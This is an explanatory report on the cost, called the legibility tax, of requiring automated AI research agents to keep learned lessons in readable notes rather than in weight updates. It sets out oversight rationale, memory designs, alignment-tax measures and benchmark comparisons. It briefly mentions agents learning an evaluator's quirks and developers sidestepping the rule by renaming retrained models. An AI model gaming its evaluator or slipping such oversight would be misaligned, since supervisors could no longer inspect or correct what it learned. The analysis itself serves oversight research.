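# The cost of requiring automated AI researchers to keep their judgment in readable form

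## What would the requirement ask of an automated researcher?

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. AI companies are building such agents mostly for research on AI itself. The agent writes training code, starts runs on a computing cluster, reads the results and chooses what to try next. An agent that did this for months could learn from the experience and keep what it learned in two main ways. Its developer could train the model further on the record of its work, which changes the numbers inside the model. Or the agent could write its lessons into files and reread them later. Anyone with access can read the files, but nobody can yet read everything that a round of training taught a model.

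The readable-memory requirement would make an automated researcher keep what it learns from its own work in notes, logs or code, and not in the model's weights. Writers on AI safety have suggested agents that learn only through text, but have also worried that such agents would lose out to rivals. Obeying the rule would probably lower performance or take more compute or time, and this burden is called the legibility tax. Its size depends a good deal on exactly what the rule forbids.

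### What the agents do now

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on automated research, but neither claims to have an automated researcher in the full sense. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, that it has an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time was below the human total. OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary, and they count hours of work, not discoveries. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

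Anthropic measures something different, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At this level the agent completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work it measured. This figure, too, is self-reported. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic concedes the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that there is a risk in using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

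People still mostly keep research judgment for themselves, meaning the learned sense of which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing or believing. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic writes that people have the advantage "for now" in picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to believe and seeing when to give up on an approach. To test how fast that advantage is shrinking, the company collected 129 moments from real sessions in which one of its researchers had taken a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Since Anthropic picked moments where the person had chosen badly, the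 result does not show that the models are better than its researchers in general. It does suggest that models are acquiring some research judgment, and the readable-memory requirement would matter little if they were acquiring none.

### Where an agent can keep what it learns

These agents run on large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function, and its weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the function does. Developers set the weights by training the model on text and tasks, and a change made through training is called a weight update. In most products the model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same while people use it.

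A frozen model can still take in new information through its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. Instructions, earlier conversation and the output of experiments all have to fit there, and the window empties when the session ends. An agent therefore needs a store outside the window if it is to use next week what it learned today. Text memory is one such store, made up of notes, lessons, logs or code that the agent writes, keeps between sessions and reads again.

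Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the arrangement into two equations, which also make it easy to see what the rule would fix in place:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step t, the agent receives an input x and uses a reading procedure R to fetch whatever is relevant from its memory M. A function π with weights θ then picks an action a, given the agent's goals g. An updating procedure U revises the memory based on what happened (o) and any signal of success or failure (r). Du stresses that a good U not only adds lines to a file but also summarises, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes material. Such an agent can improve with experience through changes to θ, M or both. Under the readable-memory requirement, θ would not change in response to the agent's own work, and M would have to be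 in a form that people can read.

That second condition allows much of what Du lists as storage for M, because summaries and scratchpads in ordinary language, database tables, and libraries of working code are all readable. Whether it allows vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode pieces of text, depends on how they are used. Many agents use them as an index. The system converts each stored note into a vector, compares it with the vector of the current question, and fetches the closest notes. The notes remain text, so a supervisor can still read them but can't clearly see why the system fetched one note and not another. Other designs store vectors in place of the text and feed them straight into the model's internal computation. The requirement as defined above would exclude this kind of memory because, although it sits outside the weights, a person who opened it would find only numbers.

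Stored experience also differs in how much the agent has condensed it. Du separates records of single events from general knowledge, and gives the example of an assistant whose user corrected a date format on three different days. The three entries can become a single entry saying that the user prefers day, month, year. Condensing many raw records into a few general lessons is called consolidation, and an automated researcher would have to do it with records of its experiments.

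### The same lesson as a note and as a weight update

Suppose an agent is looking for changes to a training recipe that make a language model learn better. It tries 28 changes on a small model, because small runs use less compute, and compares each with an existing baseline. Twelve of them help. It then repeats those twelve on a model thirty times larger, for a total of forty runs. Seven of the twelve gains had appeared mostly in the first tenth of the small run, and all seven disappear on the larger model. Four of the other five hold up.

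In a project that Anthropic described in June, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between a floor and a ceiling set for the task, while two human researchers had recovered about 23%. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent that learned from such a project which gains to distrust would have acquired some research judgment.

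Under the readable-memory requirement the invented agent would write something like this:

> Gains that show up mainly in the first tenth of a small run do not hold at thirty times the size. All seven such gains vanished (runs 29–35), while four of five other gains held (runs 36–40). Sizes in between were not tested. Any early gain should be rerun at the larger size before it is recommended.

At the start of its next project, the agent reads the note into its context window, but its weights are unchanged.

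To store the lesson as a weight update, the developer would turn the transcripts of the forty runs into training material. Recommendations that held up at the larger size count as good examples and those that failed count as bad ones. A training procedure computes, for every weight, which small change would make the good recommendations more likely, and shifts all the weights a little in that direction. In the usual notation the new weights are

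$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where L measures how far the model's choices fall short of the good examples, ∇L is the direction in which that shortfall grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After many such steps the agent, shown a new change with an early gain, will tend to pass over it. It needs no note to do so and spends none of its context window on one.

A supervisor who opens the note finds a claim, the count behind it and a limit on where it applies. She can look up runs 29 to 35. If she sees that five of those seven runs changed the learning rate (the η above, which sets the size of each training step), she may suspect that the agent drew the wrong conclusion. She can then order more runs, or reword or delete the note without changing anything else the agent has written down.

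With the weight update, she can still read the transcripts that went into the training and compare the model's recommendations before and after. But she doesn't know what rule the model learned. "Distrust early gains" fits the forty runs, and so do "distrust changes to the learning rate" and a general pessimism about small experiments. To tell these apart, she must first think of them and then build tests on which they disagree. If she decides that the lesson was a mistake, the simple remedy is to go back to a saved copy of the old weights, which also discards whatever else the same training taught.

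The comparison makes the note look more informative than it is. The frozen model's training affects how it interprets the note, and it may misapply or overlook the advice, so even a perfect record of the notes would not fully explain why the agent acted as it did.

### Three strengths of the rule

A regulator or a company could write the requirement strictly or loosely. The strict version forbids updating the agent's weights based on its own work, so the lesson from the forty runs exists only in the note and the logs behind it. It also forbids test-time training, in which a system updates its weights while working on the problem it is meant to solve. The developer can still train on other material, such as books, licensed data or exercises designed by people.

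An interval version would allow the lesson to be trained into the weights only at set times, say once a quarter, after a review. Until then the agent would work from text memory. At the review, people (probably helped by AI systems, given the volume) would read the notes and transcripts the developer proposes to train on, remove lessons they think are false or dangerous, and test the updated model against the old one before it takes over. In the example, the reviewers could spot the five learning-rate runs before the lesson stops being readable. The protection this gives depends on the length of the interval and on how much experience has accumulated by the end of it.

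The loosest version allows weight updates at any time, provided each comes with a written account of the experience used in the training and what the developer, or the agent itself, expects the update to teach. This account might be almost identical to the note above, but it describes the weights from outside. If the training in fact taught the model to distrust changes to the learning rate, the account would still have "early gains" in it, and a reader could not discover the mismatch without running tests. Under the strict version, the agent learns from the note itself, so a false note tends to show in what the agent does, whereas an account that merely accompanies an update can be wrong without affecting the agent.

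### How close present agents come

Commercial coding agents already work under something close to the strict version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with an empty context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of plain text file that carry knowledge from one session to the next. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions and conventions. Claude writes the other kind, called "auto memory", to save what it learns as it works, such as build commands, debugging insights and notes on how the code fits together. Auto memory is on by default. Each code repository has its own directory for it, and the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (roughly four thousand English words) at the start of each session.

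During a long session, the program may also replace the earlier conversation with a summary to save room. The summary can drop a detail that still matters, but the program reads the main memory files back in from disk, according to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025). The same piece recommends recording the reasons for a consequential decision along with the decision, so that whoever comes later can evaluate them when conditions change. The run numbers in the forty-run note serve that purpose.

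Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, achieves a similar result through a more elaborate process, which users have to switch on. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex then remembers preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and "known pitfalls", which would include the forty-run lesson. Vaughan (2026), an outside developer, describes the steps in *Codex CLI Memory Internals*. One agent, running on a small model, reads the raw log of a session and extracts a memory and a summary. A second agent consolidates these extracts into a file called MEMORY.md and a shorter digest, which the program puts into the context window when a new session starts. Vaughan's *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (2026) reports that the results are stored on the user's own machine as files and database records, and OpenAI advises users to review the files before sharing the directories that hold them. Codex can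 also keep know-how as code. OpenAI's *Customization* describes a "skill" as a folder with a text file of instructions and, if needed, scripts that the agent runs.

In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) see these products as part of a wider trend. They say that agent builders have for some years been moving capability out of the model's weights, first into the context window and then into the software around the model, and that an agent may become more reliable without any change to its base model. Developers have commercial reasons for this that are unrelated to oversight.

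Claude Code's practice differs from the requirement in three ways. Claude Code lets the model decide what is worth saving, and in some sessions the model saves nothing, whereas an automated researcher under the requirement would have to keep notes and include the runs behind them. The notes also typically hold simple facts, such as build commands, and it is much less clear whether an agent can write down something as loose as a sense for promising experiments. Finally, the files do not bind the agent. Anthropic describes them as context, not enforced configuration, and directs users who want to block an action for certain to a separate mechanism that runs before the agent uses a tool.

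The larger gap is that a developer can keep an agent frozen for its whole working life, then train its successor on the logs of everything it did. The forty-run lesson would then enter the successor's weights a few months late, and the note might be lost. This breaks the strict version if the successor counts as the same researcher. Training on the logs would then belong under the interval version, with the time between releases as the interval and the tests before release as the review. If the successor counts as a different researcher, a developer could fully comply with the strict version while retraining every week, by giving each week's model a new name.

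## How can its price be measured?

A figure for the legibility tax needs a unit as well as the version of the rule it applies to. Researchers have dealt with the same problem for safety measures in general under the name "alignment tax", the extra cost of a safe system over the best system a developer could build without the safety measure. (An aligned AI system is one that pursues what people want from it.)

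### From extra development time to a tax

The idea of such a cost began as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a careful project takes longer because it needs extra code and testing and can't do everything the fastest way. He proposed that a careful project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's, would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project that cut every corner. The comparison assumed that both projects had the same ideas and similar computing resources, so that they differed only in care.

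According to Wiktionary, the phrase "alignment tax" first appears in a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea, used it for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry counts developer time, extra compute and lost performance as part of the tax. At one extreme there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system, and at the other the tax is so high that the safe system is useless.

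In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano aimed for safe AI that is as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means, without restricting which techniques developers can use. He would call a method successful if its share of total resources shrank towards zero as systems became more powerful. The readable-memory requirement appears to miss this target because it forbids a technique. But Christiano also pointed out that it is easy to tell that banning a technique is uncompetitive in general and very hard to know by how much. Measuring the legibility tax means estimating how much less competitive the requirement makes AI.

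### Performance, compute and delay

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the end of 2022. A performance tax is how much less the system can do than an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, compute and pay for people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

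For the readable-memory requirement, let W be an agent that may learn through weight updates and R an agent that may learn only through text memory. Write S(C) for the score an agent reaches with an amount of compute C. The performance lost at equal compute is then

$$T_{\text{perf}} = S_W(C) - S_R(C)$$

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

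A gap of six points on some test is hard to interpret, so Leike suggested converting it into compute. If C(s) is the compute an agent needs to reach a score s, the extra compute for equal performance is

$$T_{\text{comp}} = \frac{C_R(s)}{C_W(s)} - 1$$

Suppose W solves 70 of 100 test problems with 1,000 hours of computing, while R solves 64 in the same time and needs 1,300 hours to solve 70. The performance tax is six problems and the compute tax is 30%. If R never solves 70 however long it runs, the compute tax at that score is infinite, although the performance tax may still be small.

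Leike illustrated his version with systems that produce several answers and keep the best one. A system that always needs two answers to match its rival has an overhead of 100%. He gave 40% for a system that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the extra work is three answers on a tenth of the tasks, which is 30% by his own definition. He also counted only inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model. That would be unfair here, because W uses compute for training during the work, and R uses it to write, condense and reread notes. C has to include all of it.

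Delay is the simplest of the three. If t(s) is the calendar time at which an agent first reaches the score s, then

$$T_{\text{delay}} = t_R(s) - t_W(s)$$

Using extra compute does not necessarily cause delay, since a laboratory with spare machines can often run more experiments at the same time. A delay also does not necessarily mean worse results.

The main burden would differ across the three versions of the rule. Under the loosest version, a developer ends up with the same weights as a rival and pays for the written accounts, which is a development tax. Under the interval version, the main burden is delay, because the lesson from the forty runs waits for the quarterly review. The strict version requires no review and no spending on training from the agent's own experience, but R may choose worse experiments than W would.

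Any of these taxes can also be negative. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. But Leike recounts that people who compared answers on average preferred a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, so the tax was negative when measured by user preference. Jeremy Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites other researchers' work on an "alignment bonus", in which training on human feedback reduced capability in models below about ten billion weights and improved the scores of larger ones. The legibility tax may also be negative on some tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, report that a system learning through notes beat weight updates on five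 mathematical search tasks with less than a fifth of the computation.

### A slower researcher falls further behind

Leike's division concerns one system at one time. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) considered how a cost affects a developer with rivals. He assessed each proposal on its safety and two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

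Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date, and gives an example in which their relative importance depends on how AI develops. If the first project to reach some level of AI then improves so quickly that nobody can catch up, a system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, the 100 days hardly matter, and quality and price determine which system wins.

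A less capable automated researcher falls short on both of Hubinger's measures. It is less competitive on performance, and because the laboratory uses it to develop the next model, it also slows down training.

The forty-run project can supply some numbers. Suppose a rival's agent, whose weights have absorbed the lesson about early gains, skips four useless runs that the note-keeping agent still makes. If waiting for runs takes up nearly all the time, the note-keeping agent takes forty steps where its rival takes thirty-six, and works at 90% of the rival's speed. After t months at a fraction v of the rival's speed, the laboratory is (1 − v)t months behind. If progress doubles every D months, the rival is ahead by a factor of

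$$2^{(1-v)t/D}$$

These examples set D at four months, roughly the doubling time that Anthropic gave in June for the length of task AI agents can complete. Task length is only one measure of progress, so the figures are illustrations. A laboratory working at 90% of its rival's speed is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months behind after a year, and the factor is 2^(1.2/4), or about 1.23. The table gives the same calculation for a laboratory that is 30% slower and for one that stops for three months and then works at full speed.

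| Handicap | Months behind after one year | Rival's lead after one year | Rival's lead after two years | Lead after one year if progress speeds up research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower throughout | 1.2 | 1.23× | 1.52× | 1.44× |
| 30% slower throughout | 3.6 | 1.87× | 3.48× | 2.83× |
| One delay of three months | 3.0 | 1.68× | 1.68× | 2.41× |

The one-off delay sets the laboratory back more at first, but a 10% slowdown sets it back just as much after thirty months, and by more after that. The quarterly wait under the interval version looks more like the one-off delay, because the wait doesn't grow from one quarter to the next. That holds only if the agent can work nearly as well from the notes in the meantime. Otherwise the laboratory also suffers a slowdown.

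The last column adds the effect of better agents speeding up research. It assumes, for illustration only, that each doubling of progress adds a fifth of the original research speed. The laboratory at 90% speed is still where its rival was 1.2 months earlier, but the rival now gets more done in that time, so its lead grows from 1.23 to 1.44 times. Leike described another way the gap could widen. If each generation of AI systems has a much higher performance tax than the one before, the taxes compound.

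The effect of a compute tax also depends on the share of the budget it applies to. In Leike's example, automated alignment research would cost 1% as much as developing a new model, so a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for such work, which doesn't compete in a market. A laboratory that used automated researchers for most of its ordinary model development could tolerate only a much smaller tax.

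### Which rival to compare with

Every formula above needs a value for W, which outsiders may have no good way to get. A laboratory may be using the best weight-updating agent internally and saying little about it. Or that agent may not exist yet, because nobody has let an agent train for months on its own research. If a rule came into force early, nobody would ever find out what such an agent could do.

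Programs that search for mathematical constructions are already hard to compare fairly when one of them is secret. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares simple ways of sampling solutions from a language model with an elaborate system called ShinkaEvolve, using the same budget of $20 per result. One simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. The paper lists the published results of AlphaEvolve, Google's closed system, only for reference, because AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much higher, and it uses more knowledge of the problems. AlphaEvolve doesn't retrain its model as it searches, but a secret agent that updates its weights would also be hard to compare fairly.

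A weak W makes the legibility tax look smaller than it is, and a weak R makes it look larger. A weak R is an easy mistake when a team has spent months tuning its training procedure and only an afternoon on the notes. The same frozen model with no memory is a useful third agent in a test, but it can't replace W. Comparing it with R shows how much the notes help, while the legibility tax is how far R still falls short of W.

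Most outside researchers can afford to retrain only small models, and the legibility tax may be different in large ones. Canale studies how the cost of reaching a fixed safety target grows with a model's capability. He proves that if this cost is a sum of parts growing at different rates, a trend fitted to small models underestimates how fast the total grows in large ones, because the fastest-growing part is too small to show in the small models. It is unknown whether the legibility tax has such parts. In the alignment bonus he cites, small models instead overstated the cost, so a trial on a model of eight billion weights could either underestimate or overestimate the tax in larger models.

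### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison gives W and R the same starting model, tasks, compute, evaluator and number of runs. The rest of the system around the model should also match, except for how it learns. Liu and colleagues come close to this design. They took two existing search systems that use test-time training and replaced only the weight updates with written memory, keeping each system's rules for choosing which earlier solutions to build on and the program that scores solutions. They also ran each system with neither weight updates nor written memory. But they copied the scores for weight updates from the original papers instead of rerunning those experiments, so differences in software or luck could account for part of a small gap.

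Luck matters a lot in this kind of work, because what counts is often the single best solution, and the best of many attempts tends to improve with the number of attempts. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026), a study of how to divide a search between a cheap model and a strong one, reports both the average and the best result at 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget. On one task, packing circles into a square, the best result at half the budget was 2.5059 for the search that used only the cheap model and 2.4637 for a search that picked between the two models at random. The random search had the higher average over runs, 2.3531 against 2.3214, but the spread of the cheap model's results was 0.1660, about five times the difference between the averages. A researcher with one run of each could have reported either method as the winner. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* offers a measure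 that accounts for luck better, the probability that a method matches a given rival within a given budget.

The evaluator is easy to hold fixed when a program can check the answer, as with circle packing. This is harder for research judgment, where the evaluator may be a person or another model. W trains on the evaluator's scores, so it could learn the evaluator's quirks along with the research. R can also write these quirks into its notes, though a reader may notice them there. Judging both agents at the end with an evaluator that neither has encountered would reduce the effect of these quirks on the comparison.

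A test on one problem also doesn't measure how well research judgment carries over to the next project, which is its main use. *EvoDisco* (2026), a study of memory methods for agents, has a procedure that could be adapted. The agent works through a set of training tasks once and may write to its memory after each. The researchers then freeze the memory and test the agent on unseen tasks, keeping the underlying model the same throughout. To measure the legibility tax, researchers would give W the same training tasks in the same order, let it update its weights, freeze those too, and test both agents on the unseen tasks.

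## Does readable memory match weight updates on discovery tasks?

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from discovery problems, in which a system tries to beat the best known answer to a single question and a program scores every attempt. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on such problems, written notes beat weight updates. How far to trust that result depends on how much the training was helping and on what a frozen model could already do without it.

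### Search with a frozen model

Google's AlphaEvolve prompts a frozen language model to write a program, runs and scores it, and stores everything in an archive. For the next attempt, it takes earlier programs from the archive and asks the model to improve on them. Hand-written rules select these programs, favouring high scores but giving weaker programs some chance too. A search like this keeps everything it learns in the archive as code, scores and text, so it would satisfy even the strict version of the rule.

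One standard test problem, which goes back to Paul Erdős in 1955, starts with splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size. For each possible difference, we count the pairs, one number from each group, that have it. The question is how low the count for the most common difference can be, as a fraction of n, when n is large. An explicit construction proves an upper limit on the answer, so lower is better, and a computer can check each attempt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best human construction gave 0.380927 and AlphaEvolve's gave 0.380924. Mathematicians have proved that the answer is above 0.379005, so all the systems compete within a range of about 0.002.

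### Training on the problem itself

Yuksekgonul and colleagues saw the frozen model as the weak point of this approach, because however good the prompts become, the model is the same on the ten-thousandth attempt as on the first. Their system, TTT-Discover (January 2026), applies test-time training to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

A run has 50 rounds. In each round, the system picks eight earlier solutions from its archive, favoring those whose descendants have scored well and those it has rarely tried. The model writes 64 new attempts from each, 512 in all, and the scoring program grades them. The system then uses reinforcement learning on the whole batch to make one update to a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The update makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

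Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which suits a model that will do the same kind of job thousands of times. In a discovery search only the best attempt counts. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a weighting that grows exponentially with its reward R:

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta R} \text{ over the group}}$$

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Three of them beat the average of 0.825, so ordinary training would encourage all three. With β = 10, the values of w are about 0, 0.36, 0.98 and 2.66. This method encourages only attempts with w above 1, which here means only the best one. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original weights. The researchers found no single β that worked well across tasks, so the system sets it separately for each group.

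The paper estimates that a run costs around $500 on a commercial training service. It compares training with two methods that use the same 25,600 attempts without training. One asks the frozen model 25,600 separate times and keeps the best answer. The other is OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Two problems in the table involve combining a function with itself, an operation called convolution. The goal in AC1 is the lowest possible peak in the result, and the goal in AC2 is the flattest possible result. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor.

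| Problem | Best human | 25,600 separate attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| AC1 (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| AC2 (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Removing noise from gene data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPU kernel, microseconds (lower) | 1371.1 | 5390.3 | not run | 1161.2 |
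| Scheduling contest (higher) | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | not run | 848,414,228 |

TTT-Discover leads in every row, although a later version of AlphaEvolve scored higher on AC2 (0.9610). The OpenEvolve column probably understates what a frozen model can do, because OpenEvolve packs so much history into its prompts that in many attempts the model ran out of context before finishing its answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues noted this but left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original program.

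Experiments that switched off one part of TTT-Discover at a time on the GPU kernel task are a better guide to the value of training. The full system's kernel ran in 1,203 microseconds by the paper's own timing. The time rose to 2,061 with the archive but no training, and to 5,274 with training but no archive, barely better than the 5,352 from separate attempts. So most of the gain came from reusing earlier solutions, which a frozen model can also do. But the frozen model's kernel took 71% longer to run than the trained model's, and it was slower than the best human one. A readable-memory requirement that worsened results this much on every task would be a serious drawback.

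### Notes in place of training

Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME), which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, gives a frozen model two written memories. Guideline memory holds practical lessons about getting programs to run and score well, and strategy memory holds ideas that have raised a score. The system updates both every two rounds.

For guideline memory, the frozen model reads a summary of recent outcomes, including errors, and may propose up to three lessons. Each lesson contains the situation that triggers it, the reason, and the action to take. In one published example, the trigger is an error message, the reason is that a random-number function doesn't accept a setting for number format, and the action is to convert the numbers afterwards. The software then compares the words in the new lesson with those in each stored lesson. If the two share at least half of their combined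 vocabulary, it keeps the old text, adds one to a counter and notes the round. Otherwise it stores the new lesson, so the same advice in different words could take up two places. A lesson drops out after 20 rounds if no later round has reaffirmed it, and the store holds at most 24 lessons.

The model adds to strategy memory when a new program outscores the one it came from. It reads both programs, the differences between them and their scores, then writes two to four sentences on the idea behind the change. The instructions forbid mentioning particular functions or variables, so that the idea can apply to a program written quite differently. In one note, the model recommends that when several positions in a search tie for the highest peak, the program should average the directions of improvement for all of them instead of picking one.

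The model then sorts the notes into families that share an idea and writes one entry for each family. Each entry explains how the method works, the different ways programs have used it, which kinds of program each way suits, and what may be changed. It also cites the programs it draws on, much as the forty-run note kept its run numbers.

Before the search builds on an earlier solution, the model reads short summaries of the strategies and chooses one that seems likely to help, given what that line of programs has already tried. A second call to the same model turns that strategy's full entry into an instruction for the program, or proposes a new idea if no strategy fits. Only half of the new attempts get an instruction, but all of them get the guidelines.

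Liu and colleagues tried this inside two systems, TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve. ThetaEvolve is an earlier system that trains an eight-billion-weight model on its own search over 65 rounds. Besides the problems above, they used AC3 and a determinant problem. AC3 is a version of AC1 in which the function may take negative values. In the determinant problem, the goal is to find a 29-by-29 grid of plus and minus ones with the largest possible determinant, a number that can be computed from any square grid. The "neither" column gives results for a frozen model that still has the archive.

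| System and model | Problem | Weight updates | Neither | Text memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Erdős (lower) | 0.380932 | 0.380957 | 0.380927 |
| | AC1 (lower) | 1.50525 | 1.505242 | 1.504329 |
| | AC2 (higher) | 0.9472 | 0.944771 | 0.949248 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Erdős (lower) | 0.380876 | 0.380945 | 0.380862 |
| | AC1 (lower) | 1.50287 | 1.505966 | 1.502745 |
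| | AC2 (higher) | 0.9591 | 0.953682 | 0.960784 |
| ThetaEvolve, Distill-Qwen3-8B | AC2 (higher) | 0.9469 | 0.947375 | 0.948148 |
| | AC3 (lower) | 1.4930 | 1.519277 | 1.464224 |
| | Determinant (higher) | 0.5764 | 0.571085 | 0.579938 |

Text memory has the best score in all nine rows. The rows for gpt-oss-120b are the most informative because both text memory and training clearly improved on the frozen model with only an archive. On AC2, training raised the score from 0.9537 to 0.9591, and text memory raised it to 0.9608. On AC1, the improvement from text memory was about 4% larger than the improvement from training.

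In Liu and colleagues' searches with Qwen3-8B, training and notes produced working programs at similar rates on AC1 and the Erdős problem, so the notes' advantage didn't come just from preventing errors. Searches with notes more often built on a program that combined an idea from the program's own branch of the search with one from another branch. Such programs made up 24.7% of the selected starting points with notes and 18.6% with training on AC2, and 10.2% and 8.2% on AC1. This may be partly because a written strategy can carry an idea from one branch to another.

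### Where the saving comes from

Liu and colleagues measured compute and running time only with Qwen3-8B inside TTT-Discover, on three problems, and not with gpt-oss-120b. TTME used 82.8–84.6% fewer arithmetic operations (FLOPs) than training, even counting all the extra calls that write and apply notes, and its running time was 47.7–58.4% shorter. On AC1, for example, operations fell from 29.47 to 4.53 billion billion and running time fell from 11.76 hours to 5.36. Because text memory also scored better, the compute tax as defined earlier is around −84%.

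The running times leave out the time spent evaluating programs, which on these problems can take up to 1,000 seconds per attempt. If evaluation added 20 hours to each method, the AC1 run would take 25.4 hours instead of 31.8, a saving of 20%. An automated researcher whose experiments each train a model would save an even smaller share, since most of its time and compute goes into the experiments.

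For such an agent the number of experiments matters more, and TTME did well on this too. Inside TTT-Discover, it passed the trained models' final scores within 25 of the 50 rounds, on all three problems and with both models, which would halve the number of programs to evaluate. The saving may be smaller, however, because a training run may have reached its best score some rounds before the end.

### How firm the result is

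The biggest weakness, already mentioned, is that the scores for weight updates come from the original papers. Liu and colleagues produced the scores in the other two columns themselves, using a different program to serve the model, at least for gpt-oss-120b. They presumably also ran the training with Qwen3-8B, since they timed it and analysed its searches, but the comparison uses the published scores. If their setup produces slightly better scores than the original one, every row is biased towards text memory.

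This may be happening in two rows. On AC1 with Qwen3-8B, and on AC2 inside ThetaEvolve, the frozen model without notes did slightly better than the published training result. Either training achieved nothing on those problems or the two setups aren't quite equivalent. Either way, beating the trained model there is weak evidence that notes help.

The margins are small too. Text memory beat weight updates by 1.9% on AC3, by a few thousandths of a percent on the Erdős problem, and by less than 1% everywhere else. Small gains can matter in mathematics, and AlphaEvolve's Erdős record was an improvement of only 0.000003. But Liu and colleagues give only one score for each setting, so we can't tell whether such margins are due to luck. Their ThetaEvolve configuration lists one random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, while the original lists three.

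In the two tables, notes beat training on the Erdős problem by 0.000014. Two results from the frozen gpt-oss-120b differ by nearly three times as much. It reached 0.380906 with 25,600 separate attempts, but a worse 0.380945 with the same number of attempts and an archive of earlier solutions (lower is better). Reusing earlier solutions was expected to help, and it did help greatly on the GPU kernel.

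Liu and colleagues ran TTME on gpt-oss-120b with only one of its two stores, guidelines or strategies, and the results were mixed. On the Erdős problem, either store alone did almost as well as both. On AC1, the version without guidelines scored 1.505644 and the version without strategies 1.505981, so removing either store lost at least 90% of the gain. With just one store, TTME would have lost to weight updates on AC1 and AC2. Its win on those two problems depends on a particular arrangement of notes, and a less careful design would have shown a positive legibility tax.

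Liu and colleagues also combined notes with training, using Qwen3-8B. The combination scored 0.944141 on AC2, below notes alone (0.949248), training alone (0.9472) and the frozen model with neither (0.944771). They read this as support for replacing training with notes. It could equally mean that the combination was untuned, or that scores vary a lot by chance. Training helps by itself, yet adding it to notes lowered the score by 0.005, more than twice the margin between notes and training.

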